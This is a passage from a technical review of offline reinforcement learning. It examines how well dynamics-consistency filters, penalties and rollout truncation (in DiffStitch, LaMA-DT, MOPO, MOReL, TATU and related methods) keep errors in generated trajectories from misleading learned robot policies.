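Even a filter that rejects 95% of bad segments can leave a dataset that is nearly half bad. Suppose a generator produces 900 bad segments and 100 good ones, and the filter passes 5% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. It then accepts 45 bad segments and 50 good ones, so 47% of the accepted segments are bad.

Before filtering, bad segments outnumber good ones 9 to 1. The filter passes 5% of bad segments and 50% of good ones, which multiplies that ratio by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and leaves 0.9 bad segments for every good one. If only 10% of the generated segments had been bad, about 1% of those passing the same filter would have been bad. The generator's quality therefore matters as much as the filter's. A stricter threshold helps only if it lowers the pass rate for bad segments by a larger factor than the pass rate for good ones. When good and bad segments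 have similar deviations, a stricter threshold mostly just reduces the amount of data.

Generating new segments until one passes doesn't reduce the share of bad segments among those accepted. Each attempt has a 4.5% chance of producing an accepted bad segment and a 5% chance of producing an accepted good one, so the accepted segment has a 4.5/9.5, or 47%, chance of being bad, regardless of how many attempts it took. The procedure takes about ten attempts per accepted segment.

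Retrying until enough segments pass can make the data worse when some starting points are harder than others. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time from starting point A and always wrong from starting point B, and the filter accepts 50% of good segments and 5% of bad ones. With 1,000 attempts from each point, the filter accepts 455 segments from A, 5 of them bad, and 50 from B, all bad. About 11% of the accepted segments are bad. If the system instead keeps trying until it has equal numbers of accepted segments from A and B, just over half are bad. A limit on repeated failures, like the one in MADiTS, can reduce this problem as well as save time.

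A second filter with the same pass rates would reduce the bad share from 47% to about 8% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If it passed exactly the same segments, the share would stay at 47%. Checking models trained on the same dataset probably fall between these two cases.

### Wrong rewards and hidden errors

DiffStitch's reward model assigns a reward to every generated step, but the filter doesn't check these rewards. If the model assigns a reward of 5 to a step worth 1, a generated bridge with perfect state transitions still passes, and the learner trains on the wrong reward.

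A model can predict rewards accurately but dynamics poorly. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a system that plans with a learned model, on a simulated running task. All five had small errors in predicted reward, but their errors in predicted movement varied widely. The largest model had one of the best reward fits but the worst movement predictions, and its return collapsed. DiffStitch faces the opposite risk, accurate dynamics with inaccurate rewards, but the comparison shows that testing one doesn't replace testing the other.

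When the designer knows the reward formula, the simplest remedy is to calculate the rewards from the generated states and actions. AdaptDiffuser does this with the recomputed states, so the reward matches the movement the robot would actually make. If the rewards come from measurements, a researcher could train several reward models and reject steps on which they disagree, though these models could also share errors. DiffStitch's published experiments don't test either remedy.

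The filter also doesn't test whether an episode should have ended. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so a generated trajectory in which the robot falls and then recovers could never appear in the recorded data. The checking model has no data from after a fall, so it can only extrapolate there. A rule that detects falls would remove these trajectories.

An overall distance can also hide an error in the one quantity that matters. Vakalis tested how well three image-based models predicted the effect of changing a running robot's action, five steps later. The predicted change in the models' internal features pointed in almost the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part concerning the robot's speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A filter based on the overall distance could easily have passed these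 predictions. Giving speed more weight in the distance would help, if the researcher knows beforehand that speed matters.

### Small errors over many steps

DiffStitch starts each prediction from the generated state, so it accepts the same small error at every step. If each step of a bridge has a true error of up to 1.51, a robot that carries out the actions could be up to 60 units from the planned state after 40 steps. This assumes that the dynamics don't enlarge errors and that all the errors point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, the total would be closer to 10 units. A generator that makes a robot slightly too fast at every step is nearer to the first case.

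The effect on value can be large. The robot that moves 1.3 metres per step when its real limit is 1 metre covers 13 metres in 10 steps instead of 13 steps. With γ = 0.9, this makes the starting value of a reward on arrival 1.37 times what it should be. The learner then assigns this route a higher value than a feasible one that takes 12 steps.

A multi-step check can catch this by predicting the result of several actions in a row. AdaptDiffuser's formula chains one-step predictions. Yu and colleagues use a diffusion model that generates all the later states together from the first state and the complete action sequence, which is meant to prevent errors from compounding. ASTRO measures the distance between these states and the intended ones, and feeds it back to the planner to improve the actions. The final dataset contains the states the actions are predicted to reach instead of the planner's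 original states.

ASTRO also tests the timing before it fills the gap. It samples pairs of states from the proposed sequence and compares the number of steps between them with the learned estimate of the number needed. If the average mismatch is too large, it discards the sequence. This test could catch a sequence in which a robot covers 13 metres in 10 steps. Yu and colleagues report better policies on several benchmarks, but the gains come from the whole method, including its choice of destinations.

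In longer checks, the checking model's errors also accumulate, sometimes without visible signs. Berger and colleagues studied a widely used type of world model that predicts compact summaries of camera images. In 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high and soon fell to normal levels, but the predicted body positions kept moving further from the real ones. The model's predictions drifted back towards familiar situations, whether or not the real robot would have reached them. The model also overestimated the rewards.

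That drift may not affect every model. In the same paper, an ensemble working on HalfCheetah's joint angles and speeds became unstable and showed high disagreement when it started from an unfamiliar state, a failure that is much easier to detect than drift. Khan and Šiljak saw no such drift in their image-based models, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. However, disagreement became less informative, as its rank correlation with the error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after fifteen. A reasonable compromise is to check overlapping stretches of perhaps five or ten steps, with a threshold calibrated on recorded stretches of the same length.

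### States that no later step starts from

A dataset can mislead a learner even when every transition in it is correct. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in methods that train on short rollouts from recorded states. It defines an *edge-of-reach* state as one that a rollout can reach on its last step but no policy can reach earlier.

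In the corridor, suppose rollouts start in cell 0 or 1 and last two steps. A rollout can then reach cell 3 only on its last step, by moving right twice from cell 1. Cell 3 appears in the data as a next state but never as a state in which the robot acts, so training never corrects its value. If the network happens to output 5 for moving right from cell 3, the target for Q(2, right) becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(1, right) rises towards 4.05, although no return in the corridor exceeds 1. A consistency filter would remove none of these rollouts, since every step is real.

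To show that this happens in practice, Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions, and replaced its learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. They changed nothing else in the training procedure. The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the penalty drops to zero, as it would in any similar method. If model error were the main problem, the scores should have improved.

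| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Performance collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d but fell much less on HalfCheetah. The last column shows the proposed remedy, RAVL, which trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The estimates tend to differ on states the Q-functions have never trained on, so the lowest is usually conservative.

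Two further results support the explanation. In a simple two-dimensional task, correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states restored learning, although these were only 0.4% of the states sampled. On the D4RL tasks, the unpenalised method's Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰ with a learned model. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and close to the real ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertain states also tend to be hard to reach. They add that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

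Later work supports the claim about short rollouts. A target built from H predicted rewards gives the final, possibly untrained value a weight of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and about 0.006 after 512. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that rollouts of 64 to 512 steps limited overestimation of values without a penalty, while short ones led to severe overestimation. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in which longer rollouts reduce accumulated errors in the values but increase those in the model's predictions.

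Whether filtered data has this problem depends on how the filter discards data. According to Sims and colleagues, learning Q-values safely requires every next state used in a target to be well represented among the states where transitions begin, unless the episode ends there. DiffStitch meets this condition along its bridges because each generated state leads to another step, the last step joins a recorded trajectory, and the filter discards the whole bridge if a test fails. MADiTS regenerates the parts it cuts, so each intermediate state in a completed trajectory is followed by another step.

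Filters that judge each transition separately can violate the condition themselves. If CABI kept its 20% of transitions at random, the next step in a rollout would be kept only one time in five. Otherwise, the learner would have to estimate the value of the state reached from similar states elsewhere in the data. A filter that keeps a trajectory only up to its first bad step also leaves a final state with nothing after it.

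The harm done by errors that pass the filter also depends on the learner. TD3+BC is vulnerable to them because its targets use the value of the policy's own action in the next state. IQL's targets also use a value for the next state, but IQL doesn't search for the action with the highest estimate, so it should exaggerate errors less. Behaviour cloning and Decision Transformer don't use such targets.

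A fixed dataset should be less harmful than the rollouts in Sims and colleagues' experiments, where the policy learned to head for untrained states and so produced more transitions leading to them. They didn't test filtered datasets from a diffusion generator. A researcher can measure such a dataset's exposure to this problem without a simulator, by counting the accepted transitions that end in a state with no other transition starting nearby.

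## Does the filter improve the learned policy?

In published simulator tests of DiffStitch, MADiTS and LaMA-DT, policies trained on filtered data scored higher than policies trained on the same system's unfiltered output. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing false steps, because a filter also changes how much generated data remains and how closely it resembles the recorded data. Some generators with no filter have produced gains at least as large as DiffStitch's.

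### Switching the filter off

The most direct evidence comes from *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system and keep the rest. Li and colleagues ran one on Hopper, training IQL and TD3+BC on every bridge DiffStitch generated, including those the filter would have rejected. The filtered version did better in every case. They published the results only as a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

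Hopper is also the robot on which DiffStitch helped most. It makes up a third of the locomotion datasets in the paper's main results but accounts for about 73% of the total gain under IQL and 69% under TD3+BC. On HalfCheetah, the average gain with either learner was only about 1 point. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about the filter's effect on tasks where the whole method barely helps.

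Yuan and colleagues removed the dynamics check from MADiTS on three tasks with simulated teams, one about covering landmarks and two about chasing prey. In each recorded episode, one agent had acted at random throughout. They trained behaviour cloning policies with five random seeds, and the average return was lower on all three tasks without the check. The policies trained on unchecked data still did much better than those trained on the recorded data alone.

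Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, so training can't have optimised these policies for false rewards. Inconsistent segments more likely did harm by pairing an observation with an action that wouldn't produce the movement shown, which the policy then learned to copy. A method that estimates Q could have this problem and inflated values as well, so the consistency check might matter more for TD3+BC than this ablation suggests.

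Yuan and colleagues also measured the consistency of the generated data. Each agent observes the positions of the others, so in a faulty trajectory, different agents' observations can place the same agent in different spots. Across 1,000 episodes, this discrepancy was nearly half as large with the full method as with a version that lacked both the dynamics check and the step that regenerates the movements of weak agents. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the check alone. The measure also compares observations only with one another, so the discrepancy would be zero if every agent observed a teammate making the same impossible jump.

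The clearest numbers come from LaMA-DT. Zhao and colleagues tested it on ML30, a set of 30 robot-arm tasks, and on two locomotion tasks in which a simulated robot must move in a given direction.

| Task | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| ML30, success rate (%) | 62.1 ± 3.4 | 69.8 ± 1.7 |
| Cheetah-dir, average return | 883.1 ± 15.9 | 937.8 ± 9.6 |
| Ant-dir, average return | 285.8 ± 12.6 | 328.5 ± 8.4 |

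If the spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds, the gaps are between 3.5 and 5 times their standard errors. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, but gaps this large on all three tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

### What LaMA-DT's filter selects

LaMA-DT generates four candidate trajectories from each recorded starting point and keeps the one with the highest average across six scores. Only one of these scores directly measures transition consistency.

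The selection reduces dynamics errors. Zhao and colleagues put the simulated robot into each generated state, applied the generated action and compared the outcome with the generated next state. Unlike a learned checking model, the simulator can't have the same errors as the generator. Mean squared error fell from 0.0089 to 0.0031, so a typical error shrank from about 0.09 to 0.06 standard deviations.

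But filtering also brought the generated states closer to the recorded ones. The average distance to the nearest recorded state fell from 0.483 to 0.438, and a measure of how much the two distributions differ fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Either change could help a policy even if the dynamics errors had done no harm, for example by training it more on states it will encounter.

Removing the objective that trains the language model to predict next states does not isolate the effect of the consistency score, because that objective also helps train the generator and shapes the policy's starting weights. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, ML30 success fell to 61.7%, about the same as with no filter. On Cheetah-dir, the return fell to 842.3, well below the 883.1 that LaMA-DT achieved without filtering, so the loss of the filter can't account for the whole drop.

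Another experiment shows how much the filter depends on its candidates. Zhao and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of generation. At a temperature of 0, the four candidates from one starting point should be identical, leaving the filter nothing to choose between. The scores at this setting were 63.0% on ML30 and 896.8 on Cheetah-dir, close to the unfiltered results at the default temperature of 0.4. At 0.8 the candidates varied more, but the scores dropped to 59.6% and 874.9 even with the filter on, probably because the best of four candidates was often still poor.

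The paper also doesn't specify whether the filtered and unfiltered policies received equal amounts of generated data. If the unfiltered policy trained on all four candidates, it had four times as many generated trajectories. Zhao and colleagues found elsewhere that performance often levels off or falls when the generated data reaches 1.5 times the size of the recorded data. Some of the apparent benefit of filtering could then come from using less generated data.

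LaMA-DT also labels each training trajectory as real or generated, and sets the label to "real" at test time. The policy can therefore learn from generated trajectories without fully imitating them. This may make the filter look less important than it would for methods that don't use the label, such as TD3+BC and IQL.

Even with that protection, most of the gain on Cheetah-dir came from the filter. Adding unfiltered generated data raised the return by 12, which is within the spread between runs, and filtering raised it by another 54.7.

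### DiffStitch's gains as a whole

The main DiffStitch results compare complete systems. They show whether the generated data helped, but not how much the filter contributed, because the gains also depend on the choice of trajectories to join, the diffusion model and the reward model. The table gives average normalised scores over nine locomotion datasets. SER, which later papers call SynthER, has no consistency filter.

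| Learner | Recorded data only | SER | DiffStitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 79.5 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| TD3+BC | 75.4 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 73.1 | Not tested | 76.1 |

SER, which uses neither stitching nor a filter, achieved more than four-fifths of DiffStitch's gain under IQL but less than a tenth under TD3+BC. This may be because bad transitions harm TD3+BC more than IQL, or because stitching matters more for TD3+BC. The results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

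Some of the largest individual gains are uncertain. On Hopper medium-replay, TD3+BC rose from 64.8 ± 19.2 to 79.6 ± 13.5. As with the threshold sweep, how clear this gain is depends on whether Li and colleagues used 3 seeds or 10. The gain of 14.8 is barely larger than its standard error with 3 seeds (13.6), but about twice its standard error with 10 (7.4). Other gains are clear with either number of seeds, such as TD3+BC's rise from −3.3 ± 0.4 to 29.8 ± 6.9 on pen-human.

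One result in the same paper shows the limits of what passing the filter means. Li and colleagues varied the mix of recorded and augmented data on HalfCheetah medium-expert:

| Recorded : augmented | TD3+BC | IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| 4 : 1 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| 1 : 1 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

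When trained only on augmented data that had passed the filter, all three learners did about as badly as a random policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise. The result is surprising because, by their description, an augmented trajectory contains two complete recorded trajectories as well as the bridge, and a learner should do quite well with those. Perhaps the learners in this experiment were trained only on the generated segments. In that case the data may have lacked variety, since a bridge shows how to get from one trajectory to another, not how to keep running for 1,000 steps. Passing the filter wasn't enough to make this data usable by itself. When recorded and augmented data are mixed, the recorded data may do much to prevent such poor performance.

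When Li and colleagues kept only 20% of Hopper medium-replay, IQL scored 51.0 on the recorded data, 13.0 with SER and 67.8 with DiffStitch. A generator trained on so little data can evidently make the policy much worse, and DiffStitch's filter may have prevented some of that harm. But SER usually trains the policy on generated data only, whereas DiffStitch keeps recorded data in every batch, so mixing may also explain part of the difference.

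In AdaptDiffuser's main results, Liang and colleagues report scores 20.8% higher than Diffuser's on mazes and 7.5% higher on locomotion. These gains don't isolate the effect of filtering either, because they include the effects of fine-tuning on new trajectories and of choosing those trajectories partly by reward.

### Generators that do without a filter

Removing inconsistent steps does not seem to be essential, because at least one generator does well without it. *GTA* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Trajectory Augmentation, which has no separate dynamics model and discards nothing for inconsistency. It adds a limited amount of noise to a recorded trajectory, then removes the noise while steering towards a higher return than the original had. The more noise it adds, the further the result can move from the recorded trajectory.

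Lee and colleagues tested it on the same nine kinds of locomotion dataset with eight seeds. CQL and MCQ are two other offline algorithms designed to avoid overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions.

| Learner | Recorded data only | SER | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 76.9 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| IQL | 78.5 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| CQL | 78.6 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| MCQ | 84.5 | 82.8 | 85.9 |

GTA raised TD3+BC's score by 7.7 points and IQL's by 7.6, while DiffStitch raised them by 4.8 and 4.3. The two papers trained their learners differently, as the unequal starting scores indicate, so the comparison between the methods isn't fair. Still, GTA's results show that a generator can produce gains of this size on these benchmarks without a consistency filter.

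A second unfiltered method, GODA, has been compared directly with DiffStitch. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Boulet, 2024) introduces GODA, which generates single transitions using a diffusion model conditioned on high future reward. Over twelve locomotion datasets, IQL averaged 62.1 on recorded data, 65.1 with DiffStitch and 66.2 with GODA. The corresponding averages for TD3+BC were 59.0, 62.0 and 62.4. These differences between DiffStitch and GODA are small relative to the spreads. The gap was much wider on three maze datasets, where IQL averaged 47.5 with DiffStitch and 68.1 with GODA.

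Huang and colleagues copied nine of the twelve DiffStitch results from the original paper and ran the method themselves only on the mazes and on data from random policies. On the random data, DiffStitch changed each score by less than 2 points. This data had few good trajectories to connect to, and a filter can't add more.

The MADiTS experiments also include a comparison with MADiff, a diffusion model for teams of agents, which Yuan and colleagues used to stitch trajectories without a dynamics check. On the datasets with one random agent, average scores over three tasks and three learners rose from 27.0 on the recorded data to 40.1 with MADiff and 45.8 with MADiTS. MADiff thus achieved about 70% of the gain without a filter. MADiTS also corrects the weakest agents, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 30% comes from the filter.

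Omitting the filter can hurt the policy, however. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on mazes where a robot earns a reward only at the goal, SER lowered IQL's average score from 52.0 to 37.0, while GTA raised it to 62.8. In one AntMaze task, where a four-legged robot walks through the maze, SER lowered the score from 58.8 to 17.1. On tasks in which the policy sees only images, SER lowered the average from 42.7 to 27.5, while GTA raised it to 45.4.

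A consistency filter might have removed some of SER's bad transitions, but inconsistency is only one possible cause of SER's poor results. Lee and colleagues point out that a rare signal, such as the end of an episode, can disappear when a generator keeps too little of the original trajectory. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, losing a few such signals could ruin the data even if every remaining step obeyed the dynamics. The learner matters too. When Huang and colleagues tested SER with behaviour cloning on an image-based running task, retraining only the policy's last layer, SER raised the average from 33.5 to 37.5.

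### How many bad steps there are to remove

A filter can improve the policy only to the extent that the errors it removes would have harmed it. Lee and colleagues describe dynamics violations in their experiments as generally minimal, and they accept that GTA may bring little benefit on tasks where violations are critical. The errors are small partly because GTA generates long segments, and a generator that models how steps follow one another leaves less error for a filter to remove. On HalfCheetah medium, the error measured against the simulator fell from 0.0111 for 16-step segments to 0.0065 for 128-step ones, and isolated transitions had errors at least five times larger than the longer segments.

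However, a few steps can be very inaccurate even when the average error is low, and a rule based on the largest deviation is designed to catch those steps. Huang and colleagues measured the combined next-state and reward error of SER's transitions on Walker2d medium-replay, and found a mean squared error of 0.5 with a spread of 1.7. If that spread is across transitions, most must be fairly accurate and a few very wrong, because a squared error can't be negative. For example, the figures would be the same if 92% of transitions were perfect and 8% had a squared error of about 6.3.

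If each step of a 20-step trajectory had an independent 8% chance of a serious error, about 81% of trajectories would contain at least one. A generator can therefore have a low average error and still produce mostly flawed trajectories, so the share of trajectories with at least one serious error would be more useful here than the mean error.

Errors also differ greatly between datasets. On Walker2d data from a random policy, SER's mean error was 2.7, nine times its error on the medium dataset. There is far more inaccurate data to filter out on the random dataset, but strict filtering there also leaves little data.

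An experiment by Lee and colleagues hints at how much such errors matter to the policy. They tried to raise returns more crudely, by forcing every reward in a generated trajectory to 1.3 times its recorded value and letting the diffusion model fill in states and actions to match. This raised the dynamics error from 0.0092 to 0.0851. The policy scored 50.7 on Hopper medium, compared with 60.3 for GTA's usual guidance, and 87.3 on Walker2d medium, compared with 87.1. The cruder method also lowered the true rewards slightly, so dynamics errors may not explain the whole loss on Hopper. But the ninefold increase in error apparently did no harm on Walker2d, so a filter tested only there might well have seemed useless.

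### Controls that would isolate the filter

DiffStitch's pseudocode specifies a fixed number of generation attempts, so turning on the filter leaves fewer augmented trajectories. The learner still draws the same proportion of its batches from them, so it sees each one more often. Suppose DiffStitch generates 10,000 bridges and 3,000 pass the filter. The ablation by Li and colleagues compares a policy trained with those 3,000 against one trained with all 10,000. The simplest control would be a third policy, trained with 3,000 bridges chosen at random. If it did as well as the filtered one, selecting bridges by dynamics-model consistency would have added nothing.

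MADiTS comes closer to a fair comparison because it keeps generating until it has a preset number of trajectories. The versions with and without the check should therefore end up with equal amounts of data.

Comparing equal amounts of filtered and random data wouldn't be enough to show that consistency itself helps, because DiffStitch's filter favours short bridges and LaMA-DT's selected states lie closer to the recorded ones. To test this, a researcher could choose random bridges whose lengths and distances from the recorded data match those of the accepted bridges. Any remaining difference in the policy's score would be much easier to attribute to consistency with the dynamics model.

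Tuning the threshold gives the filtered version another advantage, since the unfiltered version has nothing to tune. Suppose the filter has no effect, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, and each threshold gets three seeds. The best of four thresholds will then score about 3 points higher than no filter on average, by chance. Choosing the threshold with one group of seeds and reporting scores from another would remove this bias.

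A score alone isn't enough to tell whether the filter reduced model exploitation. To test that, one would compare the return that each policy's Q-values predict with the return the policy earns in the simulator. If the unfiltered data contains false shortcuts, the Q-values learned from it should overestimate return more than those learned from the filtered data, even when both policies earn the same return.

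Li and colleagues compared returns before and after stitching for states on the low-reward side of joined trajectories, and most had a higher return afterwards. But the new return includes the rewards on the far side of the bridge, so it is valid only if the robot can get across. Even a bridge through a wall would look like an improvement by this measure. They did not test this by placing the simulated robot at the start of each accepted bridge, carrying out the inferred actions, and checking where it ended up.

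## How does discarding compare with penalising, truncating or correcting?

Instead of discarding a doubtful transition, a learner can keep it at a reduced reward or end the rollout there. A generator can also use a dynamics model to correct a trajectory while producing it, and people can correct the dynamics model itself. Penalties and truncation come with mathematical guarantees, but these assume a reliable bound on the model's error, which the practical algorithms don't have.

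### Subtracting a penalty

MOPO keeps every step of a rollout but lowers the reward of the doubtful ones. It replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose again that the model wrongly predicts that moving left from cell 0 of the corridor leads to the dock. For a robot in cell 1, the route through cell 0 earns 0.9 under the model, while the real route earns 0.73. A penalty above 0.19 on the false step makes the real route score higher. If u is too small to produce such a penalty, the robot still walks into the wall.

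Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where u is never smaller than the model's true error. At each step of a predicted run, the model's next state and the real next state may differ in average real value. The gap between a policy's predicted and real returns is exactly γ times the discounted sum of these differences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds the total variation distance, no difference can exceed u/(1 − γ). A penalty of λu with λ = γ/(1 − γ) is therefore at least as large as each step's contribution to the gap, so the penalised return never exceeds the real one.

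Let E(π) be the discounted sum of u along a predicted run of policy π. If training finds the best policy π̂ under the penalised rewards, then for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λE(π)

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate π's return by λE(π), and the penalty subtracts another λE(π). For the behaviour policy, E should be small, since the model learned from that policy's data. The trained policy should therefore perform at least nearly as well as the behaviour policy. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001 at every step, the possible loss is 19.8 out of a maximum return of 100.

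In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune λ by hand. MOPO still averaged 36.7 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which is nearly the same algorithm without the penalty. MOPO scored lower than MBPO only on Hopper medium-expert, with 23.7 compared with 56.0. The overall improvement may not come only from avoiding model error, because Sims and colleagues found that such penalties also steer policies away from states whose values training never corrects.

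A policy trained with a penalty can also learn new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping. Under the new rewards, the best recorded trajectory had a return of 1,808.6, compared with 4,016.6 for MOPO's policy and 2,971.4 for MBPO's.

### Ending the rollout at an unknown step

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit. They train several forward models and measure the largest disagreement between any two of them:

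disc(s, a) = the largest ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ over all pairs i, j

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the next state is HALT, which has no exit and earns −κ at every step. In the corridor, disagreement about moving left from cell 0 would make that move lead to HALT, so the robot would head right. A policy also can't cross a doubtful region to reach a reward on the far side. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO may have an advantage here, because its policies can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

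The theory behind MOReL calls a state and action *known* if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1, and the distribution of starting states is known. For any policy,

- predicted return ≤ real return + 2γα/(1 − γ)²
- predicted return ≥ real return − 2γα/(1 − γ)² − 2E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

Here T is the number of real steps before the policy first takes an unknown action, and E[γᵀ] is the average of γᵀ. The upper limit restricts model exploitation, and the lower limit restricts excessive caution. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the first error term is 19.8, the same as in the MOPO example. The last term is about 1.3 if the policy takes its first unknown action after 500 steps, but 181 if it does so after 10. MOReL can therefore badly undervalue a good policy that soon leaves the data. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case,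 no offline algorithm can do much better.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward function. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its end state a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward. A reward of 0 deters the policy from entering that state only if continuing is worth more than 0. In a task where every step has a reward of -1, ending the run immediately would look like the best plan.

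In experiments, Kidambi and colleagues used the disagreement among four models to judge which states and actions were known. The return under their pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. Without the model's end state, performance often fell sharply after a few hundred policy updates.

The MOReL paper reports an average D4RL score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, with the MOPO score copied from the MOPO paper. A later comparison on newer versions of the datasets gives 64.3 and 49.4, which roughly halves the gap. The two methods also optimise their policies differently, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a hard limit.

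### Limiting the accumulated uncertainty

A test of single steps can miss a long series of small errors, as DiffStitch's does. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with TATU, which adds up the uncertainty along a rollout:

Uₜ = u(s₀, a₀) + γu(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵗu(sₜ, aₜ)

TATU cuts the rollout when the accumulated uncertainty Uₜ exceeds a threshold ε. It also penalises uncertain steps as MOPO does, with an extra penalty at the cut. It sets ε to the largest uncertainty on any recorded transition, divided by a constant c. If the largest uncertainty is 1 and c is 2, then ε is 0.5. With no discount, as in the published pseudocode, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.1 per step can run for five steps, while one with 0.3 per step keeps only its first. The threshold adapts to each dataset,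 but one recorded transition with unusually high uncertainty can raise it for every rollout.

Zhang and colleagues also state a guarantee in terms of the true model error, but the limit as stated is too small. They claim that, if the distribution of starting states is known, the predicted return exceeds the real one by at most r̄ε, where r̄ is the largest reward plus the largest penalties.

As a counterexample, suppose an action always leads to a state that gives no reward, but the model predicts a 1% chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If every later prediction is correct, the accumulated error stays at 0.01, and a threshold of 0.01 never truncates the rollout. With γ = 0.99 and negligible penalties, the model overestimates the return by 0.99, but the limit r̄ε is about 0.01. MOPO's formula for the gap gives the correct limit, which is γ/(1 − γ) times as large.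 With that correction, TATU's limit on exploitation has the same form as MOReL's, although Zhang and colleagues describe TATU's as tighter.

Their bound on excessive caution is also weak because it includes a term, r̄/(1 − γ), that is at least as large as the highest possible return and doesn't shrink with more data.

On 12 D4RL datasets, adding TATU to MOPO raised the average score from 49.4 to 71.3. On 15 datasets, adding TATU's rollouts to the training data raised TD3+BC's average score from 67.5 to 72.9.

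Zhang and colleagues also compared TATU with CABI, which keeps steps on which forward and backward models agree. With TD3+BC as the learner, TATU averaged 64.4 over six datasets and CABI averaged 58.8. Nearly all the difference came from Hopper and Walker2d data recorded by random policies. On the three medium-expert datasets, the two methods were within 2.3 points of each other.

The best cut-off depends on the learner. On Hopper medium-replay, the loosest threshold tested gave a score of 101.4 with MOPO but only 32.1 with TD3+BC, which scored 60.9 without generated data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad transitions harm TD3+BC more because it imitates the actions in its data.

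### Why the consistency filter has no matching guarantee

Li and colleagues prove no comparable result for DiffStitch. One obstacle is that the deviation isn't an upper bound on the true error, so it can't serve as u in MOPO's theorem. For the path through a wall, the deviation is zero at every step even though the path is impossible.

A limit on the checking model's error would solve this part of the problem. If that error never exceeds e, the true error of an accepted step is at most √δ + e. In a deterministic task where the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the resulting error in the next state's value would be at most L(√δ + e). This guarantee covers only single steps and depends on the same kind of assumption as MOPO's.

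Getting from there to a guarantee about the policy is harder, because deleting a step doesn't teach the learner to avoid its action. Suppose the filter removes the false step from cell 0 to the dock, and the data has no other record of moving left from cell 0. The value network still estimates a value for that move, and the estimate may be too high. MOPO or MOReL would have taught the learner a low value. Filtering relies on the learner to discourage such actions, as TD3+BC's cloning term does, so a guarantee would have to cover the learner as well as the filter.

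Unlike penalising, discarding works with every learner. Behaviour cloning, for example, ignores rewards, so penalising a false step would not make it less likely to copy that step.

### Filtering by distance from the data

*BiTrajDiff* extends trajectories forward and backward from recorded states. It tests whether the generated states resemble recorded ones, but not whether one state can lead to the next. As in DiffStitch, an inverse model and a reward model supply the actions and rewards.

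The first filter is an *Isolation Forest*, a standard method for finding outliers. It repeatedly splits the recorded data at random values. An unusual state takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher anomaly score. BiTrajDiff keeps the trajectories with the lowest total scores, then selects among them by predicted return.

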